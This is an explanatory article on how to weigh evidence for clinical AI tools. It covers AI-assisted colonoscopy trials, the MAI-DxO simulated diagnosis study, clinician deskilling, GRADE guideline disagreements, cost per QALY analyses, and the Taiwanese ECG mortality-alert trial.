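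Gains can also be smaller in everyday practice than in trials. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* covers 17,604 colonoscopies, in which doctors found adenomas in 29.5% of people when they used AI and 27.3% when they didn't. That gain of 2.2 points is about a quarter of the 8-point average in the pooled trials, and doctors found advanced adenomas no more often with AI (5.6% against 5.7%). The comparison relied on statistical adjustment, so other differences between the examinations may have hidden part of the effect. Still, a clinic that expects the trial average may well see a smaller gain.

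### MAI-DxO and simulated cases

A study differs most from clinical practice when it includes no patients. One example is Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, published in Science in October 2026. In this system, a language model simulates a panel of doctors with different jobs, such as choosing tests and challenging the leading diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results.

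*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the simulation. The system or a human doctor starts with a summary of two or three sentences, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to name a diagnosis. A second language model, which has the full case file, reveals only what the doctor or system asks for. A third grades the final answer against the documented diagnosis.

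The accuracy figures come from ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026).

| Simulated cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 more typical emergency cases | 80.3% | 46.8% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. They show that, when someone has already documented a case thoroughly, the system can work out which questions to ask and reach the right diagnosis much more often than a generalist working alone. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) describes earlier studies in which AI models did worse once they had to ask follow-up questions or manage with incomplete information. MAI-DxO had to do both, so its results partly answer this older criticism of AI models.

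The size of the gap depends partly on which physicians the software is compared with. Physicians who could use textbooks and online references scored 36.1%, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians without them scored 22%. The study did not include teams of specialists, although a generalist would normally refer a patient with such a puzzling illness to one.

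The simulation is also easier than a ward in some ways, because real patients forget things and real tests may come back late or unclear. When someone orders a test that is missing from the file, the second language model invents a plausible result. The model's replies don't seem to have revealed the diagnosis, since physicians checked 508 of them and found none that did.

A more serious limitation is that none of the patients in the hard cases were healthy or had a harmless condition, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false positives. Suppose 1,000 people see their doctor about tiredness and 10 of them have a serious disease. A system might find nine of the 10, where doctors would have found six, but if it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, about 50 people will have tests they didn't need.

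### What a trial in live care would add

A hospital usually has to decide whether to give its doctors an AI tool, rather than choose between the tool and a doctor. A trial should therefore compare doctors who have the tool with doctors who don't, and follow what happens to both groups' patients.

The benefit to patients could be much smaller than the gap in accuracy. On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO made about 33 more correct diagnoses per 100 patients than physicians did. Suppose doctors accept its advice in two-thirds of those cases, or 22 patients. If the doctors would have reached the right diagnosis by the next morning in half of them, 11 patients get an earlier diagnosis. If that changes the treatment for half of those, five or six patients in 100 get different care, and not all of them will recover better as a result. These proportions are invented, and a trial would have to measure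 the real ones. Five patients in 100 would still be a very good result for a hospital, as long as false alarms did not do comparable harm.

Researchers have begun to test AI tools in conditions closer to real care. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports on another study in Science, by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Despite the headline, the article describes AI that steps in during a patient's treatment as something that "could become a reality" soon.

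Microsoft plans a study at the same hospital in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those physicians make independently. The study will measure the system's accuracy with real patients. But if the physicians don't see the system's advice, the study can't show whether that advice would change their decisions.

### When the software changes after the trial

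Developers replace AI models faster than researchers can publish trials of them. Handler notes that newer models have already replaced many of those in the studies published in 2025. A hospital therefore often has to decide whether the results from a trial of one version apply to the next.

There is a good case for assuming that a trial's result holds for newer software. Newer models are usually more accurate. On the hard cases in Nori and colleagues' study, GPT-4o was right 49.3% of the time and OpenAI's later o3 model 78.6%. A trial also tests the staff training and the way advice appears on the screen, which can stay the same when the model changes. If every version needed its own trial, hospitals could only use software that was years old.

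Nori and colleagues add that a system like MAI-DxO can run on models from many companies, so a hospital would not need to "version chase". MAI-DxO raised the accuracy of the models they tested by an average of 11 percentage points. That gain is useful, but it would close less than half of the gap between GPT-4o and o3, so the choice of model still matters.

However, a more accurate model can also behave differently in ways that affect patients. In the same study, o3 ordered far more tests than GPT-4o, and its average cost per case was $7,850, compared with $2,745 for GPT-4o. A hospital that switched from GPT-4o to o3 would get better diagnoses but also many more scans and biopsies. Even a new feature that sounds harmless can matter. Jackson and colleagues found that AI systems that explain their advice can gain clinicians' trust, but that clinicians may then trust the systems even when they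 are wrong.

A software update can make an alert detect more sick patients but help fewer of them. The table compares two hypothetical versions of an alert in a hospital where 100 patients are about to deteriorate.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients flagged | 80 | 90 |
| False alarms | 200 | 900 |
| Share of alerts that staff act on | 70% | 50% |
| Sick patients whom staff treat early | 56 | 45 |

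The new version flags more of the sick patients, but staff who see ten false alarms for every real one stop responding to many alarms. A test on stored cases would show the extra false alarms but not how staff would react to them.

How well a trial result applies to updated software depends on what the update changes. If the new version gives clinicians the same kind of advice, about as often, and is at least as accurate for each main group of patients, the old trial is still a good guide. If it flags different patients or gives a new kind of advice, a hospital needs new evidence about how clinicians act on its output.

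### Between a new trial and no trial

The easiest check is to run both versions on the same stored cases and look closely at those where they disagree. A hospital can then run the new version on current patients and record its output without showing it to anyone, as the Danish researchers did with half of their emergency-call alerts. This shows how many alerts staff would get.

A bridging study goes further. In drug regulation, where the idea originated, a smaller study in a new population can allow a regulator to rely on large trials done elsewhere. For an AI tool, researchers could randomise wards between the old and new versions and check that clinicians' decisions are no worse with the new one. They would rely on the original trial for evidence linking those decisions to patients' health.

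Suppose staff treat 60% of patients on time with the old version, and the researchers set a non-inferiority margin of 5 percentage points. They would need about 1,500 patients in each group, before allowing for clusters, compared with about 6,700 to detect a fall in deaths from 5% to 4%. However, the new version might get the same number of patients treated on time but miss the ones who would benefit most.

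Regulators can also agree to changes in advance. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration can authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer states which changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they could bring. It can then make those changes without applying again.

In *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Shanmugam, Rajendran and colleagues (2026) reviewed 56 publications and policy documents. They found that planning for changes was a recurring theme, but that requirements varied widely between countries. Such plans are a sensible way to handle frequent small updates, but testing only the model's accuracy can't reveal the problem in the invented example. The plans should therefore also cover how many alerts staff get and how they respond.

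Shanmugam and colleagues also discuss trials in which developers retrain the model partway through. This keeps the software current, but the result is an average over several versions. That average will understate the effect of the last version if it was much better than the first, and it may hide a late update that made things worse.

### Whether doctors lose skill

The people using a tool can change too. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced polyp-finding software in late 2021. The centres were in the ACCEPT trial, so they used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

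| Colonoscopies without AI | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 795 | 648 |
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |

The share of people in whom doctors found an adenoma fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5, p = 0.0089). This would be a worrying loss for such experienced doctors after only three months. Detection of advanced adenomas did not change, which is somewhat reassuring, but the confidence interval for that difference includes a loss of nearly half.

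The study was observational and had no comparison centres without the software, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. The patients in the second period were slightly younger and more often male, but the result held after adjustment for age and sex (odds ratio 0.69).

A heavier workload is harder to dismiss as an explanation. The data include 795 colonoscopies from the first period and 1,382 from the second, counting those done with and without AI, even though the researchers left out the first 100 at each centre after the software arrived. If the doctors were that much busier, they may have looked less carefully. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

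In a reply with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept that doctors' skills are changing but dispute that this is necessarily harmful. They argue that when software reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and can focus on other things, such as examining more of the bowel wall. They think this is unsafe only if hospitals let doctors lose the skills they need for when the software fails or misleads them. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off.

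Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, whose letter appeared alongside, are more worried. They cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors moved their eyes around the screen less when using AI, as if waiting for the software to mark something. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their own study was meant to generate hypotheses and that the next step is a rigorous trial.

Some evidence points in the other direction. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later independent colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. The study included only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result. Both findings may also be right, if the software teaches beginners where to look but makes experts less watchful.

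Budzyń and colleagues point out that the loss of skill, if real, also affects how to interpret the randomised trials. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of people before they have the software. Once they are used to it, they find adenomas in 30% of people when they use it and 22% when they don't. A trial that starts then would show a gain of 8 percentage points, although detection with the software is only 2 points higher than before it arrived. Nobody knows whether this has happened in real trials, but researchers could check by recording each doctor's detection rate before the trial begins.

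### What monitoring can detect

Hospitals can look for many of these problems by monitoring a tool after deployment. Monitoring is good at detecting sudden changes in things that happen often. If an alert normally flags 5% of patients but flags 9% in the week after the hospital replaces its laboratory equipment, someone should notice within days. Hospitals can also track how often staff follow the advice and whether accuracy is drifting, or gradually getting worse, as patients, equipment or records change.

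A decline in doctors' unaided performance may barely change their overall detection rate. Suppose doctors use AI in 90% of colonoscopies and find adenomas in 35% of those. If their unaided rate falls from 28% to 22%, the overall rate falls only from 34.3% to 33.7%, which would be easy to miss. Van de Sande and colleagues therefore recommend tracking performance with and without AI separately.

National registries can help show whether a result holds in other clinics because they collect the same measure everywhere. According to *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Norway's registry records how often doctors find a polyp of at least 5 mm. That measure leaves out the smallest polyps, which account for most of the software's gains in detection.

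Monitoring is much worse at detecting changes in rare outcomes. A hospital with 500 sepsis patients a month would need more than a year of data before an update and another year after it to reliably detect a rise in the death rate from 4% to 5%, and by then it would probably have updated the software again.

Missed cases are also hard to count. Patients whom the software clears often have no further tests, so a missed cancer may be found years later at another hospital. False alarms are hard to identify because, if an alert leads staff to treat a patient who then stays well, the records look the same as if the patient had never been in danger. A useful alert can therefore appear to be wrong, and developers who retrain the model on those records may train it not to flag patients like those it was helping.

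Ordinary monitoring can't show whether patients do better with the tool than without it, because the tool is used for every patient. A hospital can keep a comparison group by switching the software off on randomly chosen days, as the Polish centres did, which also gives doctors practice without it. Switching it off is hard to justify once a tool has been shown to save lives. After an update, the hospital could instead randomise days between the old and new versions, so that every patient still gets a version of the tool.

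## Weighing benefits against harms, burdens and costs

Even if a hospital knew exactly what a tool would do for its patients, it would still have to decide whether the benefits were worth the harms. Suppose an app that detects irregular heart rhythms leads doctors to prescribe more blood thinners, resulting in five fewer strokes and four more serious bleeds for every 1,000 people who use it. A trial can measure both effects, but it can't show how many bleeds are as bad as one stroke.

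Net benefit is the gains minus the harms, with each harm weighted by how bad it is:

net benefit = strokes prevented − (weight of a bleed × bleeds caused)

Two people who agree completely about the evidence can still disagree about whether the app does more good than harm, because they may weigh bleeds against strokes differently. If one considers a bleed half as bad as a stroke, the net benefit is 5 − (0.5 × 4) = 3, equivalent to preventing three strokes and causing no bleeds. If the other considers a bleed one and a half times as bad as a stroke, the net benefit is 5 − (1.5 × 4) = −1, so the app does more harm than good.

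### Certainty of evidence and strength of recommendations

In practice, both the numbers and the weights are uncertain. Many guideline panels handle this with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system for rating evidence and turning it into advice.

A panel first rates how certain it is about each effect. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty, and evidence from other studies usually starts at low. The panel then lowers the rating if the studies are at risk of bias, disagree with each other, are only indirectly relevant or have wide confidence intervals, or if disappointing results seem to have gone unpublished.

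The rating determines how firmly reviewers word a finding. The table combines the usual wording, from *Effects of Remote Patient Monitoring on Health Care Utilization in Patients With Noncommunicable Diseases*, with ratings that the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy published for polyp-finding software.

| Certainty | Usual wording | Finding about the software |
|---|---|---|
| High | "Reduces" | None |
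| Moderate | "Probably reduces" | Doctors miss fewer adenomas (16% instead of 35%) |
| Low | "May make little to no difference" | Deaths from bowel cancer |
| Very low | "Uncertain whether it reduces" | Number of bowel cancers |

Certainty is higher for deaths than for cancers, probably because panels rate how sure they are of a particular conclusion. It is easier to be fairly sure that an effect on deaths is tiny than to be sure that a small effect on cancers exists at all. This can happen even though the software can prevent deaths only by preventing cancers or finding them earlier.

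The panel then decides what to recommend. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt and colleagues, 2025) advises panels to make a strong recommendation only when the good effects clearly outweigh the bad ones and, in general, the certainty of the evidence is high or moderate. Otherwise the recommendation should be weak, also called conditional.

A strong recommendation implies that almost every well-informed patient would want the treatment. A weak one implies that most would but many would not, so doctors should discuss it with each patient. Weak recommendations for and against a tool are more similar than their wording suggests, because well-informed patients would make different choices in both cases.

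### Simulating the ten years after a colonoscopy

In 2025, three expert panels used GRADE to judge largely the same evidence on polyp-finding software and reached three different verdicts. All three relied on a computer simulation to estimate later cancers and deaths, which the trials had not measured.

Halvorsen, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits, burden, and harms of computer aided polyp detection with artificial intelligence*, simulated groups of 100,000 Europeans in their sixties, with and without the software. They combined the increase in adenoma detection seen in trials with observational research on how often the patients of doctors with different detection rates get bowel cancer. In effect, they treated a doctor who finds more adenomas because of the software like one who finds more without it. They also assumed that everyone attends every examination offered.

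The table shows the results for people whose first screening test is a colonoscopy.

| Per 10,000 people over ten years | Without software | With software | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancers | 82 | 71 | 11 fewer |
| Deaths from bowel cancer | 15 | 13 | 2 fewer |
| People under surveillance | 2,645 | 3,282 | About 635 more |

The text of the European society's statement swaps the two death rates, but its table has them right. It also refers once to nine fewer cancers instead of 11.

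People under surveillance have repeat colonoscopies because a doctor found polyps in an earlier one. Each time, they have to empty the bowel with strong laxatives, usually take a day off work, and face a small risk of bleeding or a torn bowel. The simulation showed no significant increase in these complications, so the main harm is the burden of the extra examinations and the worry they cause.

About 909 people must have a colonoscopy with the software to avoid one cancer (10,000 ÷ 11), and 5,000 must have one to avoid one death (10,000 ÷ 2). About 58 extra people are put under surveillance for each cancer avoided (635 ÷ 11), and about 320 for each death avoided (635 ÷ 2).

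### How reliable is the figure of 11 cancers?

The benefit is much less certain than the burden. The 95% confidence interval for cancers runs from 43 fewer to 21 more per 10,000, while the interval for people under surveillance runs from about 580 to 690 more. Benjamin Lebwohl, who helped write the American guideline, made a similar point in Becker's ASC's *AI shows promise in colonoscopy, but uncertainty remains*. He was confident that AI would lead to more polyp removals and colonoscopies, but less sure how much it would reduce cancer.

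The simulated benefit also looks optimistic. Of the 82 cancers without the software, 34 appeared after the colonoscopy. The software reduced that number by about a third, to 23. In the pooled trials, the share of people found to have an advanced lesion rose by only 10% to 16%, depending on the method of calculation. If later cancers fell by about that much, the software would prevent around four per 10,000 people instead of 11, and about 160 extra people would be under surveillance for each cancer avoided.

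The number of extra polyps found supports the same conclusion. According to the European society, doctors using the software find about 0.22 more adenomas per colonoscopy, or 2,200 more per 10,000 people, of which about 100 are advanced. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises England's health service on treatments and devices, quotes a clinical expert in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026) as saying that fewer than 0.1% of polyps under 5 mm develop into cancer.

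If nearly all of the other 2,100 adenomas were that small, removing them would prevent about two cancers at most. The other 2,098 or so would be overdiagnosed, because no doctor can tell during the examination which two would become cancer. The rest of the benefit would have to come from the 100 advanced adenomas, and the pooled trials did not establish that the software finds more of those per colonoscopy.

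However, the simulation stopped after ten years, and a small adenoma often takes at least that long to become cancer. Removing one at 62 might prevent a cancer at 78, which the simulation would not count. Surveillance starts long before such a cancer would appear, so a ten-year limit probably leaves out more of the benefit than of the burden.

The balance also looks different in countries that test stools first. Among people who had a colonoscopy after a positive stool test, Halvorsen and colleagues estimated five fewer cancers and 82 more people under surveillance per 10,000, or about 16 more under surveillance for each cancer avoided. This ratio is lower than the 58 for colonoscopy as a first test because more than half of these people would be under surveillance anyway. The estimate of five fewer cancers is uncertain, with an interval from 33 fewer to 15 more. But the figure of 58 probably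 overstates the burden in England and much of the rest of Europe.

### How much surveillance is one cancer worth?

The simulation's results can be used to calculate net benefit, with cancers avoided as the gain and extra people under surveillance as the harm. The two deaths avoided don't need a separate term, because the value of avoiding a cancer already includes the lower risk of dying.

net benefit = cancers avoided − (weight of surveillance × 635)

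The weight is how bad being put under surveillance is compared with getting bowel cancer. The table shows the net benefit per 10,000 people for four possible weights, first with the simulation's 11 cancers and then with four.

| One cancer is as bad as surveillance for | If the software prevents 11 cancers | If it prevents 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people | −21 | −28 |
| 58 people | 0 | −7 |
| 100 people | +5 | −2 |
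| 200 people | +8 | +1 |

Someone who would accept surveillance for up to 100 people to spare one person bowel cancer should want the software if it prevents 11 cancers, but not if it prevents four. Someone who would accept surveillance for only 20 people should refuse the software in either case. More research could show how many cancers the software prevents, but people would still disagree about how much surveillance is acceptable to prevent one.

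### Three verdicts

The first panel worked for the medical journal The BMJ and took the point of view of an individual patient. It included three patients, 11 healthcare providers and seven specialists in research methods. The panel made a weak recommendation against routine use (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025, *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy*). It considered the benefits small and highly uncertain, and the burdens likely to affect many patients. It added that individual patients and doctors may reasonably choose to use the software where a hospital already has it.

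The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) made no recommendation for or against computer-aided detection in colonoscopy. *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy* (Sultan et al., 2025) gives the reasons as very low certainty of evidence, more surveillance and cost. The panel first proposed a weak recommendation in favour but dropped it after public comments, according to Healio's *AGA stuck in neutral on AI-assisted colonoscopy guidance* (2025). The panel accepted that a higher adenoma detection rate is an important sign of quality, but gave priority to cancers and deaths.

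The European society made a weak recommendation for using the software in screening and surveillance, but not for people with symptoms. Its panel voted on two prepared statements, one based on placing more value on possibly avoiding cancer and death, and the other on avoiding extra colonoscopies, anxiety and overdiagnosis. Thirteen members voted for the software and six against, so the result would have been different if four of the 13 had voted the other way.

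### Why the panels disagreed

The panels largely agreed on the facts. The European panel used evidence tables that the BMJ team had prepared. Farid Foroutan, Shahnaz Sultan and Dennis Shung co-authored both the BMJ guideline and the American one.

Under GRADE, a panel that takes the patient's point of view looks mainly at benefits, harms and burdens, while a panel that advises a whole health system gives more weight to cost, staff and fair access. This difference in perspective does not explain the two panels' disagreement well, because the American panel counted costs against the software and the BMJ panel did not, yet the BMJ panel reached the more negative verdict. Considering society as a whole would not have made the BMJ panel's verdict more positive. Foroutan, Sultan and colleagues warn in a conference abstract, *Challenges with developing trustworthy, living clinical practice guidelines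 on artificial intelligence technologies*, that the extra work could make access to colonoscopy less fair.

The panels differed mainly in their values. The American gastroenterologist Larry Kim, who was not on any of the panels, told GI & Hepatology News, in an article also carried by The Hospitalist (2025), that "when evidence for benefit is uncertain, underlying values are critical". He added that other bodies could reasonably recommend for or against the software. His practice has the software in the hospitals it works with but has chosen not to install it in its endoscopy centres.

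The panels were supposed to apply patients' values but had to guess what those were. The BMJ team found that patients care about avoiding death but worry about anxiety, overdiagnosis and more frequent surveillance. It found no relevant studies of their views on this software. The two statements on the European ballot contained opposite claims about what "most well-informed patients" would choose. Researchers could find out by showing people the figures of 11, 2 and 635 and asking whether they would want the software. That would be far cheaper than another trial of polyp detection, and probably more useful to the next panel.

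The makeup of each panel may also have influenced its decision. The European panel was made up of society members with expertise in colonoscopy, while the BMJ panel included patients and many people who do not perform the examination. Specialists who do several colonoscopies a day may consider an extra one a minor burden. This is a guess, and six of the European specialists voted against the software.

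The BMJ and European panels both made weak recommendations despite the uncertainty, while the American panel (AGA) made none because of it. Declining to recommend reflects the uncertain evidence, but it leaves the decision to each clinic, which knows less than the panel did. The AGA informally tells clinicians that they should not feel obliged to use the software, but encourages them to start as it improves.

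The BMJ and American guidelines are "living" documents, which the panels intend to revise as evidence arrives. The AGA planned to revisit the question within one to two years. As of early December 2026, neither panel appears to have published a new version.

The trade-off might also change for a future panel because the AGA wants experts to reconsider how soon people need another colonoscopy. The 635 extra people under surveillance are partly a result of the current rules. If half of them had only tiny adenomas and no longer needed repeat colonoscopies under new rules, there would be about 29 extra people under surveillance for each cancer avoided instead of 58, assuming that those colonoscopies had prevented few cancers.

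### What a health technology body adds

A health technology body advises a health service on whether a treatment or device is worth its cost. Money spent on software can't pay for nurses or hip replacements, so these bodies need a common measure of health. The usual measure is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which equals one year in full health or two years at half of full health.

The Scottish Health Technologies Group (SHTG) assessed polyp-finding software in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted lower gastrointestinal (GI) endoscopy* (2025), using an economic model from Health Technology Wales. In the model, a system costs £42,554, lasts four years and assists with 71 colonoscopies a month, which comes to £12.49 per patient. Savings from avoiding later treatment reduce the net cost to £2.84 per patient.

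The average patient gains 0.0007 QALYs, or about six hours of full health, but nearly everyone gains nothing and a few people gain years. The published cost is £4,197 per QALY gained. British bodies usually consider anything below £20,000 good value, and Health Technology Wales recommended routine use.

This net benefit calculation expresses both health gains and costs in money. At £20,000 per QALY, the average health gain is worth about £14, so subtracting the £2.84 cost leaves a net benefit of roughly £11 per patient.

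The result depends heavily on a few assumptions. The cost rose above £20,000 per QALY in each of these cases:

- All the extra adenomas were low-risk ones.
- The model counted the worsening of missed low-risk adenomas only until the next screening invitation, two years later.
- Removing each harmless polyp cost as much as a full polyp removal.

The Welsh team assumed that 9% of the extra adenomas would be high-risk. In the European society's figures, only about 5% of the extra adenomas are advanced, so the true result probably lies between the main estimate and the first of these cases.

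### The cost of surveillance

Extra surveillance could matter more than any of these assumptions. SHTG does not list repeat colonoscopies among the costs in its model, although the lifetime costs of adenomas may include some of them. A colonoscopy costs about £745, so if 635 more people per 10,000 each had one more colonoscopy, this would add £47 per patient, almost four times the price of the software. The total cost would then be more than £70,000 per QALY.

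The 82 extra people estimated for countries that test stools first would add only £6 per patient, bringing the total to about £13,000 per QALY. The software could therefore be good value in Britain but poor value where screening starts with a colonoscopy, even if it worked equally well in both. These figures are rough because they combine two models and leave out any further examinations.

Whether the software is worth having also depends on its price and contract. In the Welsh model, it saves money overall if it costs less than £9.35 per patient and remains good value up to £23. A hospital that used its system half as often as the model assumes would pay £25 per patient, which is above that limit. NICE's *Resource impact summary report* (2026) lists one system, GI Genius, at £29,000 to buy or £1,500 a month to rent, before tax. At 71 colonoscopies a month for four years, buying it would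 cost about £8.50 per patient, which could save money, and renting it would cost about £21, which could be only just good value.

### Staff time and waiting lists

In Sweden, AI-supported screening cut the number of mammogram readings by 44%, but polyp-finding software adds work. It lengthened colonoscopies by half a minute in the pooled trials, and NICE reports an increase of one to two minutes in some studies. Over 10,000 colonoscopies, half a minute each adds 83 hours and two minutes each adds 333. One repeat examination for each of the 635 extra people would take 476 hours, assuming 45 minutes per examination.

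This is a particular problem where patients already wait months for a colonoscopy, because each repeat examination delays somebody else's. If 3% of the people waiting had bowel cancer, 635 extra appointments would delay about 19 cancer diagnoses, compared with 11 cancers prevented. A short delay is much less serious than a cancer, so the software could still do more good than harm. But a hospital with long queues might do more good by spending the same money on extra appointments.

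### When a tool needs less proof

How much evidence to require depends on the consequences of a wrong decision. AI Consult, the Kenyan decision-support tool, costs about US$40 per 1,000 patients to run. The best estimate was that it prevented five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, though this result was not statistically significant.

Suppose a clinic manager thinks the tool has a 10% chance of working that well and a 90% chance of doing nothing. The expected benefit is 0.5 failures prevented per 1,000 patients, at a cost of $80 per failure prevented. If preventing a failure is worth more than $80, the manager should use the tool, despite thinking it probably doesn't work. The usual threshold for statistical significance would be far too strict for this decision.

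The calculation leaves out the cost of support and, more importantly, assumes that the tool does no harm. A clinic needs some evidence for that assumption, and the Kenyan trial was too small to rule out a large increase in deaths and hospital admissions. Less evidence is enough when staff can easily spot the tool's mistakes, its advice doesn't lead to further tests or treatment, and the clinic can easily switch it off. Software that suggests wording for appointment letters meets all three conditions, but software that tells doctors which patients don't need a scan fails the first, because a missed cancer may go unnoticed for years.

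A low price alone does not justify accepting polyp-finding software on little evidence. The software costs little compared with the colonoscopy itself, and the simulation showed no significant increase in complications, but each extra adenoma found can lead to years of further examinations.

In March 2026, NICE decided that hospitals in England can use six polyp-finding systems for four years while the manufacturers collect more evidence. Most of the systems it modelled appeared to save money and improve health slightly, but the probability that each was good value was only about 50%. The committee also suspected that the model left out some of the cost of surveillance.

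Allowing use on these odds is reasonable, because the estimated differences were small and a wrong decision in either direction would probably have minor consequences. NICE also made the decision easier to reverse. It will check each year that the manufacturers are collecting the evidence, can withdraw its approval if they are not, and warns hospitals to allow for a change of advice when they negotiate contracts. The manufacturers must report which sizes and types of adenoma doctors find, how patients' follow-up changes and how many people get cancer after a colonoscopy.

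The cancer figures will be hard to interpret if most hospitals adopt the software and few patients are left for comparison. NICE's experts said that a study of one of the systems is already collecting data on later cancers, and that study may provide clearer evidence.

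## Judging a positive trial step by step

NICE had dozens of trials to draw on when it assessed polyp-finding software. A hospital that is thinking of buying an AI tool often has one positive trial and the manufacturer's summary of it. Seven questions cover most of what the hospital needs to ask:

1. Is the primary outcome the one the researchers registered before the trial?
2. Does that outcome matter to patients or staff?
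3. How large is the absolute effect, and does the confidence interval exclude effects too small to matter?
4. Did the researchers compare the groups as randomised?
5. Which harms did they measure?
6. Does the result apply here?
7. Has anyone repeated it?

Asking the questions in this order saves work. If the researchers replaced the primary outcome without a good reason, or chose one that nobody cares about, the hospital can often stop before the harder questions, which require figures on its own patients and staff. The answers should lead to one of four decisions.

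| Decision | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Deploy | The benefit is well established, or the tool is so cheap, safe and easy to remove that more evidence would not change the decision |
| Deploy with monitoring | The tool probably helps here, and the hospital can check the remaining doubts by counting things such as alerts and responses |
| Run a further trial | Nobody knows whether the tool would help here, and only a comparison group can settle it |
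| Do not deploy | The likely benefit is too small to justify the harms and costs, or staff could not act on the tool's output |

### A trial designed to reduce deaths

The Taiwanese trial of software that reads electrocardiograms is good practice because it is among the strongest trials of medical AI so far. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, Lin, Liu, Tsai and colleagues (2024) randomised 15,965 patients under the care of 39 doctors. In the AI group, the software estimated each patient's risk of dying. If the risk was high, the doctor got a text message within minutes, according to the American Heart Association's *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* (2023). In the control group, doctors read the electrocardiograms without the software.

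The primary outcome was death from any cause within 90 days. MedPath's *Applying an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiographic System for Reducing Mortality*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, gives the same outcome, so the trial passes the first test. However, the entry lists a recruitment target of 15,965, exactly the number of patients analysed, so someone must have updated it after recruitment ended. That is normal, but it means the current entry can't show what the researchers originally planned. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry that holds the original entry, keeps earlier versions.

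A second trial by much the same team shows why it is worth comparing a trial's report with its registered plan. Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, tested software for detecting weakly pumping hearts on 13,631 hospital patients. They had registered a trial of 84,000 patients at several centres, with an ejection fraction of 35% or less within 90 days as the primary outcome, but they reported a trial at one centre, with 50% or less within 30 days. They recruited patients in 2022 and 2023 but did not update the registry until October 2024. To their credit, they disclose all this and give reasons for it. Their significant result (new diagnoses in 1.5% of patients instead of 1.1%) still deserves less confidence than if they had kept to the original plan.

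Death matters to patients and is hard to misjudge, which helps here because the doctors knew which patients had the software. The weak point is that the trial counted deaths only up to day 90, so a death the alert postponed from day 80 to day 100 would count as prevented. Many of the flagged patients were very ill, so it would also be useful to know how many had died after a year and how well the survivors were living.

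### One death fewer for every 140 patients

The death rate was 3.6% with the software and 4.3% without it, with a hazard ratio of 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). A hazard ratio compares how fast patients die in the two groups over the whole follow-up. When deaths are uncommon, it is close to the relative risk.

The difference of 0.7 percentage points gives a number needed to treat of about 140 (1 ÷ 0.007). Applying the limits of the interval to the control group's 4.3% gives a range from one fewer death per 78 patients to one fewer per 2,300.

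Some people would consider saving even one life in 2,300 worthwhile if the software costs little to run, but the alerts also take up doctors' time. The software flagged about 9% of patients, so at that end of the interval doctors would have to respond to about 200 alerts to prevent one death, compared with about a dozen at the central estimate. The interval therefore excludes zero effect, but it includes effects that a busy hospital might reasonably consider too small.

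The confidence interval also barely excludes no effect. It corresponds to a p-value of about 0.035, and a handful of deaths beyond the roughly 290 in the AI group would have raised the upper limit to 1.

Significant results from trials like this also tend to be exaggerated. With an interval this wide, a trial can reach significance in the software's favour only if deaths fall by about 16% or more, so if the true reduction is 10%, any such result must overstate it. A sceptic might start out thinking that the alert is unlikely to change the death rate by more than a fifth in either direction. Combining that view with the trial's result in a Bayesian analysis gives an estimate of about 10% fewer deaths, or one fewer for every 230 patients. That would still be an excellent result for a text message, and it is a more sensible figure for planning than one for every 140.

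### Where the benefit appeared

The main comparison kept all patients in their randomised groups, including the many whom the software never flagged. *Applying an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiographic System for Reducing Mortality*, a conference abstract on the same trial by Lin, Lin and Liu, gives the number of flagged patients in each group and the share who died. The other figures in the table follow from these, apart from small rounding errors.

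| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients | 709 | 688 |
| Deaths among them | 16.0% (about 113) | 23.0% (about 158) |
| Other patients | 7,292 | 7,276 |
| Deaths among them | 2.4% (about 175) | 2.5% (about 184) |

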